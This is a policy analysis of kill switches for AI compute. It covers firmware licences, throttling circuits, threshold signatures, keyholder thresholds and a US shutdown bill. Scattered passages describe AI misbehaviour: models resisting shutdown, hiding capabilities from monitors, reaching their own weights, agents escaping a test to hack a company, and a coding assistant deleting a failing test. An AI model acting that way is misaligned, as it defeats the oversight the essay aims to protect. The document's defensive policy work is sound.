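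This protection lasts only as long as the rules stay the same, and a fixed rule would soon be out of date. The design in the 2024 report therefore lets an agreed number of parties sign updates to the processor's firmware. Owners could ignore an unwelcome update, so the processor might also stop the chip unless it received an update or a new licence regularly, for example every three months. This would make the system an expiring licence again. Whoever controls the updates could add a rule that bans a competitor's method of training, or all training.

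David Dalrymple originally proposed that the first set of rules should restrict all later ones, for example by forbidding any update that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that this is "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise them, and then write a permanent layer of firmware without errors. Even if they managed it, the parties with the power to set the rules might not agree to bind themselves.

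In an appendix to the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues accept that the hardware could make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but they argue that a determined government could achieve much the same by less technical means. It could allow only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and order those providers to monitor their customers. This is a good argument about a government's power at home, but it is less convincing for a global system, which would give foreign governments influence over chips whose owners they could not otherwise command.

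The appendix proposes several protections. Law, perhaps even a constitution, could limit what the rules may cover. An international process could approve each rule, and the chips would reject any update without enough signatures. Newer chips might not work with outdated ones, which would give owners a reason to update without forcing them to, although Petrie and colleagues doubt that this incentive would be strong enough. Every chip could also permanently keep the option of returning to a minimal set of rules that restricts only cluster size.

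Of these, the permanent right to return protects best against an abusive refusal, because it doesn't depend on anyone's later good behaviour. Suppose the minimal rules allow clusters of up to 1,000 chips. If the authority turned against the owner of 100,000 chips, the owner could still run them as 100 separate clusters and serve any model that fits on 1,000 chips, but could not train a model across all 100,000. However, a dangerous model small enough for one cluster would also keep running. The limit will also become less effective as developers learn to train models over slow connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

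The appendix also covers abuse by outsiders, since an additional processor with access to everything on the chip gives intruders another target. Petrie and colleagues want this processor to be as simple as possible, with a published design that anyone can examine. It would never contact anyone without the owner's permission, so owners could keep their chips disconnected and carry updates in by hand. To guard against a dishonest manufacturer, a chip could have three such processors from different suppliers and act only when two agree, so that one sabotaged processor couldn't halt the chip.

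By 2025 the group was more openly worried about its own proposal. Petrie and colleagues write that a global regime of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", which they hope to reduce by having several major states approve every rule. They also describe a version that only produces verified statements about how an owner has used its chips, and can't force updates or block anything. That version gives a government no new means of coercion, but it isn't a kill switch, because someone would still have to stop any forbidden training run that a statement revealed.

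### Slowing chips down

An authority may not need to stop a chip completely. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory. Much of the work AI chips do is moving data, so they slow down quickly when memory is scarce or slow. Three of the four proposed controls act on a cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, by reducing its size, lowering the rate at which it responds, or delaying each response. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories beside the processing cores.

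At their strongest settings, the controls cut performance by 63 to 80 per cent on the kinds of work they affected most. An 80 per cent cut turns a ten-day job into a 50-day one. No single control is effective against every kind of work. Delaying the cache cut the speed at which a language model writes an answer by 80 per cent, but slowed its reading of the user's prompt by only 3 per cent. Each control switches within one clock cycle, but the slowest of the three whose response Ma and Forzani timed needed about 80,000 cycles to take full effect. That is less than a tenth of a millisecond on the chip they modelled.

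Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed most of these far less than the AI work, whereas switching off processing cores slowed nearly everything. Memory controls would therefore do less harm to other users of a shared data centre. But all the slowdowns were measured in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and nobody has tested the controls in real hardware.

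The proposal leaves open who or what would trigger the controls. A detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, but this would require a much better understanding of how AI models work. Alternatively, an outside authority could send a signed message, which an AI system or a person might try to block. Throttling therefore changes what a stop order does to the chip, but it doesn't solve the problems of delivering the order and preventing its abuse.

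Throttling would do less damage than a complete halt, which could make officials quicker to use it. It is also easier to hide. Without a record that owners can check, it would be the easiest of these mechanisms to abuse secretly. Tightening the limit on the cache's response rate by one step cuts performance by roughly 15 to 20 per cent, which an owner might blame on faulty equipment. A company that secretly slowed its competitor's chips by that much could delay a model by weeks. Ma and Forzani keep the controls out of reach of all software so that an AI system can't switch them off. The chip could still show its owner the current setting and the signed order behind it, in a record that software can read but not change.

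### Limits on reach and lasting damage

Chips can enforce the earlier limit of 1,000 chips per stop order by rejecting any order with a longer list, but a daily total is harder to enforce. Each chip receives only the orders that reach it, so it can't check how many others the authority has signed that day. Using separate keys for each batch of chips limits the damage from stolen keys. If 100,000 chips are divided into 20 equal batches, a thief with the keys to one batch can stop only 5,000 chips. Separate keys don't restrain an authority that holds the keys to all 20 batches.

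A chip can reject a stop order that is too broad, but it has nothing to reject when a licence fails to arrive, so a limit on breadth does not work for licences. Licences that name individual chips also make it easy to renew 99,000 and leave out the 1,000 that belong to one company. A single licence covering every chip would prevent that, but any refusal to renew it would shut down all of them.

Designers can soften the effect of a refusal by choosing what happens when a licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which chips fall to 1 per cent of their performance. A hundred thousand chips would then do the work of 1,000, which is little better than a halt for a company with customers to serve. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could revert to minimal rules when its licence expires. This keeps more of the owner's ordinary work going and should be the default wherever the danger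 comes from large training runs.

All these restrictions are reversible in principle, since a new licence or a release order restores the chip. In the 2024 FlexHEG design, however, the enclosure permanently disables the chip if its sensors detect tampering. Petrie and colleagues made this response optional in 2025 and kept it and the sensors separate from the second processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Any kill switch should have this separation, because otherwise a stolen key could destroy chips that would take months to replace.

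False alarms would still destroy some chips. If the sensors wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, an owner of 100,000 would lose 100. The 2024 design also treats a dead backup battery as tampering, so a shutdown that left chips unpowered in storage for long enough could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### What engineers have built

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated how close each was to use. He based the ratings on published work, not new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

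| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends a customer | Deployable now |
| Inspectors visit data centres | Deployable now |
| Software checks a chip's approximate location | Near-term engineering |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Licences that hardware enforces | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
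| Several parties jointly authorise a training run | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari rates remote disablement as technically needing research but politically speculative, because many states would object to it. The low rating for joint authorisation is the most worrying for anyone concerned about abuse. All the designs by Petrie and his colleagues rely on several parties signing to prevent misuse, yet joint authorisation is further from use than the switch itself. The cryptography exists, but nobody has worked out in detail how to choose the signatories, manage their keys and handle one who doesn't answer.

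He also questions some of the engineering. He thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors for each security block looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. FlexHEG puts its defences in one place, which makes them easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor slows the chip. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that a prototype was under way, built from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to meet all their security requirements. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour a global pause, also call FlexHEGs conceptual and recommend developing offline licensing in parallel.

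Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Firmware licences could come much sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a reasonably robust version would take about six months to develop, and said public documents suggested the H100 already had the necessary security features. His estimate is rough because he had no access to the chip's internal design.

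The faster route, through firmware, makes it harder to limit the chip designer's power over updates. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chips check only the designer's signature before loading it. Until new hardware can check both signatures, the rule that keyholders must also sign updates would have to be enforced by law and by outside inspection of each update.

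## Dividing the keys so that no state or company can act alone

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key among several holders, and the method works well. Deciding how many holders must agree is harder. Requiring most of them to approve a stop order makes it difficult for a few to abuse, but applying the same rule to expiring licences can let a few holders shut down chips by refusing to renew them.

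### Secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide data into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Mechanical locks can do the same job, but they are impractical. The paper gives the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

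Shamir's method instead makes each key a point on a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each keyholder a different point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15), (3, 19) and so on. Two keyholders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One keyholder cannot find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require five keyholders, the dealer uses a curve whose highest power is x⁴, which takes five points to determine. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every possible secret equally likely for anyone with too few points.

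A thief with four pieces therefore learns nothing about the key, and if seven keyholders each hold one piece, they can still use the key after a fire destroys two. But to use it, five of them must combine their pieces on one computer. Whoever controls that computer can then copy the complete key and stop chips without asking anyone.

### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature lets the keyholders sign without ever assembling the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method in detail:

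1. Each participating keyholder generates two secret random numbers for this signature only, and sends a coordinator a public value calculated from each.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of public values. Each signer checks them, computes a share of the signature from its piece of the key, its random numbers and the message, and then deletes the random numbers.
3. The coordinator adds up the shares and checks the result against the group's public key.

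The combined signature looks like an ordinary one from a single signer, so a chip needs only one public key and one check. Even a corrupt coordinator working with k − 1 corrupt keyholders can't forge it. A single signer can spoil an attempt by sending a false share or none, but the coordinator can retry without that signer if enough others remain.

Connolly and colleagues do not specify how the keyholders get their pieces. One option is a trusted dealer, who generates the whole key, divides it and then deletes it. A dealer who secretly kept a copy could command every chip alone, and nobody could tell from the signatures that the keyholders had not taken part. The keyholders of a global switch should instead use distributed key generation, in which they create the pieces jointly and no one ever holds the complete key.

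A threshold signature also hides who signed, so a company whose chips had stopped would see a valid signature but not who the five signers were. Stop orders should therefore carry five separate signatures, and the chip should check each against that signer's public key. This takes more circuitry but shows who approved the order.

There are too many licences for that. In the earlier example of 200 million licences a day, the computers of five keyholders would together have to compute a billion signature shares a day. Dividing the work still helps if each keyholder maintains its own list of eligible chips. If each licence needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, an intruder who deletes a company from one list cannot block its renewals, because the other six keyholders can still sign them. The intruder would have to change three lists.

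FROST does not protect against a future quantum computer, which might calculate the private key from the public one. This matters for chips whose public key nobody can change. Petrie suggests building several kinds of security block into each chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no cryptography.

### How many can misuse a switch, and how many can block it

If b of the n keyholders refuse to sign, n − b remain. A message cannot be signed when fewer than k remain, which is why n − k + 1 keyholders can block it.

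If k of n keyholders must sign a stop order, an abuser needs k signatures to halt chips wrongly and n − k + 1 refusals to keep a dangerous system running. With expiring licences that k keyholders must sign to renew, n − k + 1 refusals halt chips wrongly and k signatures keep a dangerous system running. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so if one kind of abuse requires one more keyholder, the other requires one fewer. When five of seven must sign, for example, a wrongful stop order takes five keyholders and blocking a justified one takes three.

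The risks differ by more than those numbers do. Suppose that an abuser has captured each keyholder with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of exactly j captures among seven is C(7, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁷⁻ʲ, where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders from seven. The abuser can issue a wrongful stop order with five or more captures, which has a probability of 0.018 per cent. Stopping chips by withholding licences takes only three or more, which has a probability of 2.6 per cent. With the same keyholders and the same rule, the abuser is therefore about 145 times as likely to be able to cause a wrongful shutdown through licences as through stop orders.

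Honest keyholders can also be asleep, unreachable or unable to decide. If each is unavailable with probability 0.2, at least three are unavailable 14.8 per cent of the time, so a justified stop order fails in about one emergency in seven. The table repeats the calculations for other thresholds.

| Signatures required, out of 7 | Wrongful stop order possible | Wrongful stop possible by refusing licences | Justified stop order fails |
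|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.018% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% | 42% |

The probabilities that keyholders are captured or absent are invented, but the trade-off doesn't depend on them. For licences to resist abuse as well as a stop order that needs five signatures, a renewal should require three signatures, not five. The drawback is that three captured keyholders could then keep a dangerous cluster running. Absence is less of a problem for licences, because keyholders can look for a missing signature until the chips use up their remaining allowance.

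### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" that would let a risky training run begin only after several parties had signed. Within one country, the signatories might include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. They compare the switch with permissive action links, devices that require authorisation codes before anyone can arm a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons it kept in allied European countries, so that neither an ally nor a disobedient officer could use a weapon without a code from the American command.

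Code locks on nuclear weapons show that a state will put a lock on something it badly wants to work. But a nuclear weapon that can't be used without its code harms nobody in peacetime, whereas a data centre without its licences stops serving its customers. The locks also restrain the people who hold the weapons, not the leader who can release the codes. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and a shutdown authority would need safeguards against its own leaders as well.

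People may defeat a lock themselves if they fear it will block a genuine order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes of Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delay in a war than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this. If an order needed approval from many keyholders, they would have a similar reason to sign blank orders in advance or lend each other their keys. Either habit would let fewer people act than the rules require.

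### Keyholders who act together

The probabilities above apply when capturing one keyholder makes it no easier to capture the next. Suppose instead that three of the seven belong to one alliance and always act together. An abuser has a 0.1 probability of capturing the whole alliance and, separately, a 0.1 probability of capturing each of the other four.

If licences need five signatures, an abuser can block them by capturing the alliance of three keyholders. If that fails, the abuser must capture at least three of the other four, which has a probability of 0.0037. The total probability of blocking licences is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0037, or 10.3 per cent, four times the earlier figure. A wrongful stop order requires capturing the alliance and at least two of the others, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.0523, or 0.52 per cent, 30 times the earlier figure. If the three allies are also unavailable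 together, with probability 0.2, a justified stop order fails 22 per cent of the time instead of 15.

An alliance can be dangerous even if nobody has captured it. If its three governments want to stop a rival's chips, they can refuse the renewals or persuade just two others to sign a stop order. They can also block every stop order against their own companies, because the other four can't supply the five signatures it needs.

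If all seven keyholders use the same model of signing device, one flaw may expose every key, even when the keyholders distrust each other. A 1 per cent chance that an intruder exploits such a flaw would raise the chance of a wrongful stop order from 0.018 per cent to about 1 per cent, and requiring more signatures would not reduce that added risk. Keyholders should therefore buy their devices from different suppliers.

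### Changing who must sign

Stopping the chips and restoring them can require different numbers of signatures. Suppose five of seven keyholders sign a stop order in good faith on false evidence. If restoring the chips also takes five signatures, an abuser who has captured three keyholders can keep the chips off indefinitely. If it takes three, the abuser needs to capture five keyholders to do that, but three captured keyholders could also undo a justified stop. The lower threshold doesn't help when an abuser has captured the five who signed the order, since only two honest keyholders remain.

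*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a more extreme version for licences, in which one signature from any of several major states would keep a chip running. The chip would stop only if all of those states refused to sign, so the arrangement would protect owners extremely well but barely work as a kill switch. With seven states and the same independent chances of capture, the chance that all seven were captured, making a wrongful shutdown possible, would be one in ten million. But a single captured state could keep a dangerous system running, and the chance of at least one capture would be 52 per cent.

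**Bloc quotas and host vetoes.** A quota limits how many signatures from one bloc count towards the five. A host veto requires the signature of the country where the chips are located. The table applies each rule to the alliance example and assumes that the host is outside the alliance.

| Rule for a stop order | Wrongful order possible | Justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of seven | 0.52% | 22% |
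| Five, with at most two from the alliance | 0.04% | 34% |
| Five, including the host country | 0.27% | 37% |

The quota gives more protection for less delay, but someone has to decide who belongs to which bloc, and alliances can change during a chip's lifetime. With the host's veto, no foreign coalition can shut down the host's data centres as long as the host government is honest and keeps control of its key, an advantage the averages don't show. But the veto also protects a government that runs the dangerous system itself, and it does not protect a company whose own government wants to stop it. Licences should never require the host's signature, because the government could then shut down any company on its territory by not signing.

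Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand a veto over changes to the rules. If a state had no veto, the others could agree on a rule that slows the chips or models used mainly there, perhaps to force it to share its technology. When a change needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie state. But if everyone must agree, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes can also concentrate enormous power in each party that holds one.

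Chips could obey an order against up to 1,000 chips immediately but wait 48 hours before obeying a larger one, and any three keyholders could cancel the larger order during the wait. This would give honest keyholders time to react to stolen keys. An abuser could avoid the delay by splitting a large order into many small ones, since a chip can't count orders sent to other chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each signing device number everything it signs, so that a state can't secretly approve two conflicting updates. The devices could use the same record to enforce a daily limit, and an abuser would then have to alter five devices or extract their keys to exceed it. In a real emergency, an AI agent spreading across many data centres could still do a great deal of damage during the 48-hour delay.

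### Consent to firmware updates

These rules offer no protection if keyholders can change them through a firmware update that needs fewer signatures. Suppose stop orders need five signatures but updates need only four. Four keyholders could install firmware that accepts stop orders with one signature, and then issue a stop order without the fifth keyholder. An update that changes a threshold must therefore require at least as many signatures as the highest threshold on the chip.

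Smaller changes can require fewer approvals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within a fixed range. The range matters more than the size of the majority, because if it let a limit on training compute fall to zero, changing that setting could have the same effect as a shutdown.

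In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major state or bloc must sign each of the expiring updates described earlier. If they can't agree on a new version, a smaller group, perhaps a majority, can extend the current one. Without that option, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

States could abuse the extensions too. All the states might agree on a stricter update, after which one of them secretly extends the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie's remedies include requiring more signatures for an extension and making chips report which version they run. But among three major states, requiring two signatures would let any two coerce the third by threatening to withhold theirs, and a state could claim that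 chips that failed to report were lost in transit. Proving that nobody signed an update is also harder than proving that someone did. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that it would probably take evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to let owners decline updates, since they would accept only those that gave them more freedom. A coalition could then never use an update to add a restriction, but it also couldn't respond to a new danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

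The safest arrangement is probably to require six or seven signatures for any update that affects the kill switch, and to let the current version keep working when the keyholders disagree. Outdated rules would sometimes stay in force for years, but no keyholder could stop chips by refusing to sign an update.

### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on a key under divided control since 2010. The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. Those checks depend on one root key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, manages the key through an affiliate and keeps it in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

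Normally, ICANN staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the sites every three months and use the root key to sign the working keys for a coming period. At each site, seven volunteers hold keys to safe deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the module, and at least three of them must take part. Another seven people hold pieces of the key that protects the backups, and five of them can rebuild it. ICANN follows a published script, broadcasts the ceremony and releases the records.

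The signatures expire, so if no ceremonies were held for a long time, computers that check the signatures would reject genuine answers. The system resembles expiring licences in this respect. A threshold of three out of seven suits it because blocking a ceremony at a site would take refusals from five of its seven volunteers.

In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a key-signing ceremony by several days while a locksmith drilled it open. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteer keyholders from travelling. Some sent their keys to ICANN and watched by video as its staff used them to sign enough material for nine months instead of three. The extra signatures protected the system against another cancelled meeting, but during that ceremony one organisation's staff had physical control of everything needed to sign. A shutdown authority should decide before an emergency who may relax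 its rules in this way.

ICANN's experience is good evidence that people can run a divided key in public for many years, but much weaker evidence that rival states could do so. Both sites are in one country, whose government could seize them, and the volunteers don't represent governments. The volunteers also approve routine technical material, whereas the keyholders of a kill switch would have to decide whether a danger was real and whether it justified stopping someone's chips.

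### False evidence and a single chip designer

Dividing the keys helps less against false evidence when all the keyholders rely on the same report. Suppose that each of seven keyholders has an even chance of recognising false evidence and refusing to sign, and that three refusals block the order. If they investigate separately, the order is blocked 77 per cent of the time. If all seven rely on the findings of one laboratory, which has the same even chance of recognising false evidence, the order is blocked only 50 per cent of the time. Keyholders should therefore have their own technical staff and, where possible, their own access to the evidence.

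Companies will resist giving that access to seven governments. Sastry and colleagues note that parties voting on a training run need details that may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a training run exceeded an agreed limit, but it could not show whether the resulting model was dangerous enough to stop.

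Even with divided keys, the switch still depends on whoever writes the firmware. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a group of states could set the rules for AI chips, but essentially one company, Nvidia, designs the most advanced ones and another, TSMC in Taiwan, makes them.

Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, and countries outside the blocs could trust the chip as long as the two didn't collude. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong answer. The earlier design, in which two of three processors must agree, is better for a kill switch, but it needs a third supplier independent of both blocs, which may be hard to find.

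Inspectors can also test finished chips. If they test a random one in every 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, according to Aarne and Petrie. The same formula gives only a 10 per cent chance if 100 chips are altered, and 100 may be enough for a saboteur because a few failures can stall a large training run. Aarne and Petrie also recommend assigning chips to customers at random, which would make it harder to get altered chips into a particular competitor's cluster.

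## Rules for ordering, reviewing and ending a shutdown

Five of the seven keyholders in the earlier example could sign a stop order for any reason or none, and the chips would stop. A global switch therefore needs rules on when keyholders may sign, how much they may stop, how long the order lasts and who can overturn it. No such set of rules exists. One of the most detailed national texts is the American AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026.

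Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill concerns AI models, not chips, and that companies would carry out the orders themselves. But the bill's drafters faced almost every question that would come up in drafting a global rulebook.

### What counts as a trigger

Lieu's office published a draft of the bill dated 13 July. In that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the rules cover a model if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. They cover a company if it offers such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event qualify:

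- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

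The second trigger is hard to fake because outsiders can check the death toll and, to some extent, the damage. But the government can't use it until the deaths or damage have happened. The fourth trigger requires no minimum level of harm. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. An official looking for a pretext could probably find something similar in the logs of any widely used model.

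The triggers are also too narrow in places. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and to the models behind the June export-control order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill's exemption for "structured" tests stopped applying once the agents escaped, but the bill would still cover only models offered to others. The June order responded to a jailbreak researchers had found, with no reported deaths or damage. That jailbreak would fit the bill only if officials counted a forbidden answer as an unintended goal.

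A global rulebook should cover unreleased models and dangers that have not yet led to an incident, because waiting for an incident could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. It should always require serious harm or strong evidence that serious harm is imminent. A loss of control alone should not be enough, because it can be trivial and could be used as a pretext.

The Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and models every year, and could weigh any factor he considered relevant. This lets the law adjust as computing gets cheaper, but it also lets a Secretary move the revenue limit to include one company or exclude another. A global authority could prevent this by delaying any new definition for a year and never applying it to an incident that has already happened.

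### How much proof

The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require the Secretary to show the company his evidence. He must report the incident and his reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. It also exempts nonpublic information that a company submits from freedom of information laws. This protects trade secrets, but would make it harder for journalists and competitors to discover that an order was based on very little evidence.

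How much proof an authority should need depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a shutdown costs C, and without it a disaster costing D will happen with probability p. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering when p × D is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ D.

Company B from the earlier example sells $200 million a week, which we can count as the weekly cost of stopping it. If the possible disaster would cost $10 billion, a one-week shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 2 per cent. An eight-week shutdown costs $1.6 billion and needs a probability above 16 per cent. An authority can therefore reasonably act on a suspicion for a few days, but it should need much better evidence to continue.

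But this calculation would make a poor legal test. An official who put the disaster at $10 trillion could justify the same week-long shutdown on a probability of 1 in 50,000, and nobody could prove the estimate wrong. The rulebook should instead specify the kind of evidence required. For the first order, this could be system logs or a test result, with a signed statement of who supplied it and what that person's employer stands to gain. To extend the order, the authority should have to get a second laboratory to repeat the test and give the company all the evidence except what would help an attacker. A reviewer with a security clearance could see the rest.

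The testers also need to be independent. AI companies usually hire their own auditors, and Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a proposal that officials consider having the state assign auditors to evaluations. Auditors who depend on officials for work may want to please them too, so a shutdown authority should assign auditors by lot from an approved list.

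### Who decides and who stands aside

Under the bill, the Secretary acts through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of the two officials consulted can block the order, and both serve the same president as the Secretary. Consultation may catch a technical mistake, but it offers little protection against a president who wants to punish a company.

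The bill has no rule on conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law already bars most executive officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president. That law also does not cover political hostility toward the target, or a department that is negotiating a contract with the target's competitor. A rulebook should require everyone involved in an order to declare such conflicts, and should exclude anyone whose employer, investments or current negotiations would benefit from it.

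States have conflicts of interest too. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. The 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. No member has requested such an inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, so this rule is untested.

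Copying the rule for AI would exclude the accuser and the target, but not other states whose companies compete with the target. Excluding those states too might leave nobody who understands the technology. Exclusions would also interfere with the signature thresholds. If two of seven keyholders stand aside and an order still needs five signatures, each of the remaining five has a veto. The authority therefore needs alternates who hold their own keys. Excluded states can still submit evidence.

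### How wide and for how long

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill lists actions such as suspending a single account, cutting off all users and shutting down the whole model. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must also consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as throttling a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

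Requiring a shutdown to be "proportionate" still leaves officials a lot of discretion. An official could call a full shutdown proportionate to a serious incident even if closing one account would have ended it. California's proposal would require the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That test is better because the official has to explain why each milder measure would fail. But it needs a margin for error, since nobody can be sure in the first hour that closing one account will work.

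Under the bill, a shutdown order has no expiry date. It lasts until the Secretary lifts it or a court overturns it, so it could continue just because an official has moved on to other matters. The California proposal would require officials to rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed, but they would presumably decide when that was. A fixed term is safer because, if the first order lapses after 72 hours, the authority has to justify the shutdown again, with the company able to respond. The law must also bar the authority from issuing a second order on the same evidence. Otherwise it could keep a company offline indefinitely by issuing a new order every three days.

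The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and its operating records after a shutdown order. This clause is worth copying because it lets the company restart the model if the order was wrong and lets reviewers find out what happened.

### The first seven days

If Homeland Security orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and under the bill, silence past noon on the following Monday counts as a refusal. The company can be offline for seven days before its first answer, and it may never learn why the Secretary refused.

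A company that petitioned within an hour would wait about five days, but it might need most of the 48 hours to work out what its model had done. It would also be asking the official who had just issued the order to reconsider.

The company can instead challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to petition the Secretary first, but the court generally refuses to hear a challenge while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending, so a company may have to choose between petitioning the Secretary and suing at once. Suing is probably better, since judges can suspend an order while they consider it, but the bill gives them no deadline, and courts often defer to the government on national security.

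The Secretary can also fine a company, after notice and a chance for a hearing, up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company, with $500 million a year from its model, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that sold $1 billion a week and kept half as profit would earn about $71 million a day and could pay the fine out of its profits. The maximum fine would therefore ruin a small company even if it had a good legal case, while a giant could afford to keep running a model that is actually dangerous. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would work better. The bill also lets the Attorney General sue, and a court order is harder to ignore than a fine.

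### Who pays for a wrongful order

The bill provides no compensation for a company that wins its case, and American constitutional law would probably not help much. In *Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army destroyed their Manila depots in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A government that sincerely believed it was stopping a rogue AI would rely on that ruling.

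Compensating companies for unjustified shutdowns would make officials consider the cost of a shutdown before ordering it. It would not stop a determined abuser, because the money wouldn't be their own. It might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency, but a fund paid for by a levy on AI companies would reduce that hesitation. The fund should pay whenever a reviewer finds that the evidence did not justify the order. The company should not have to prove bad faith, which is usually impossible. The fund should pay nothing to a company that withheld evidence of its own innocence, and it should recover the money from anyone who knowingly filed a false report.

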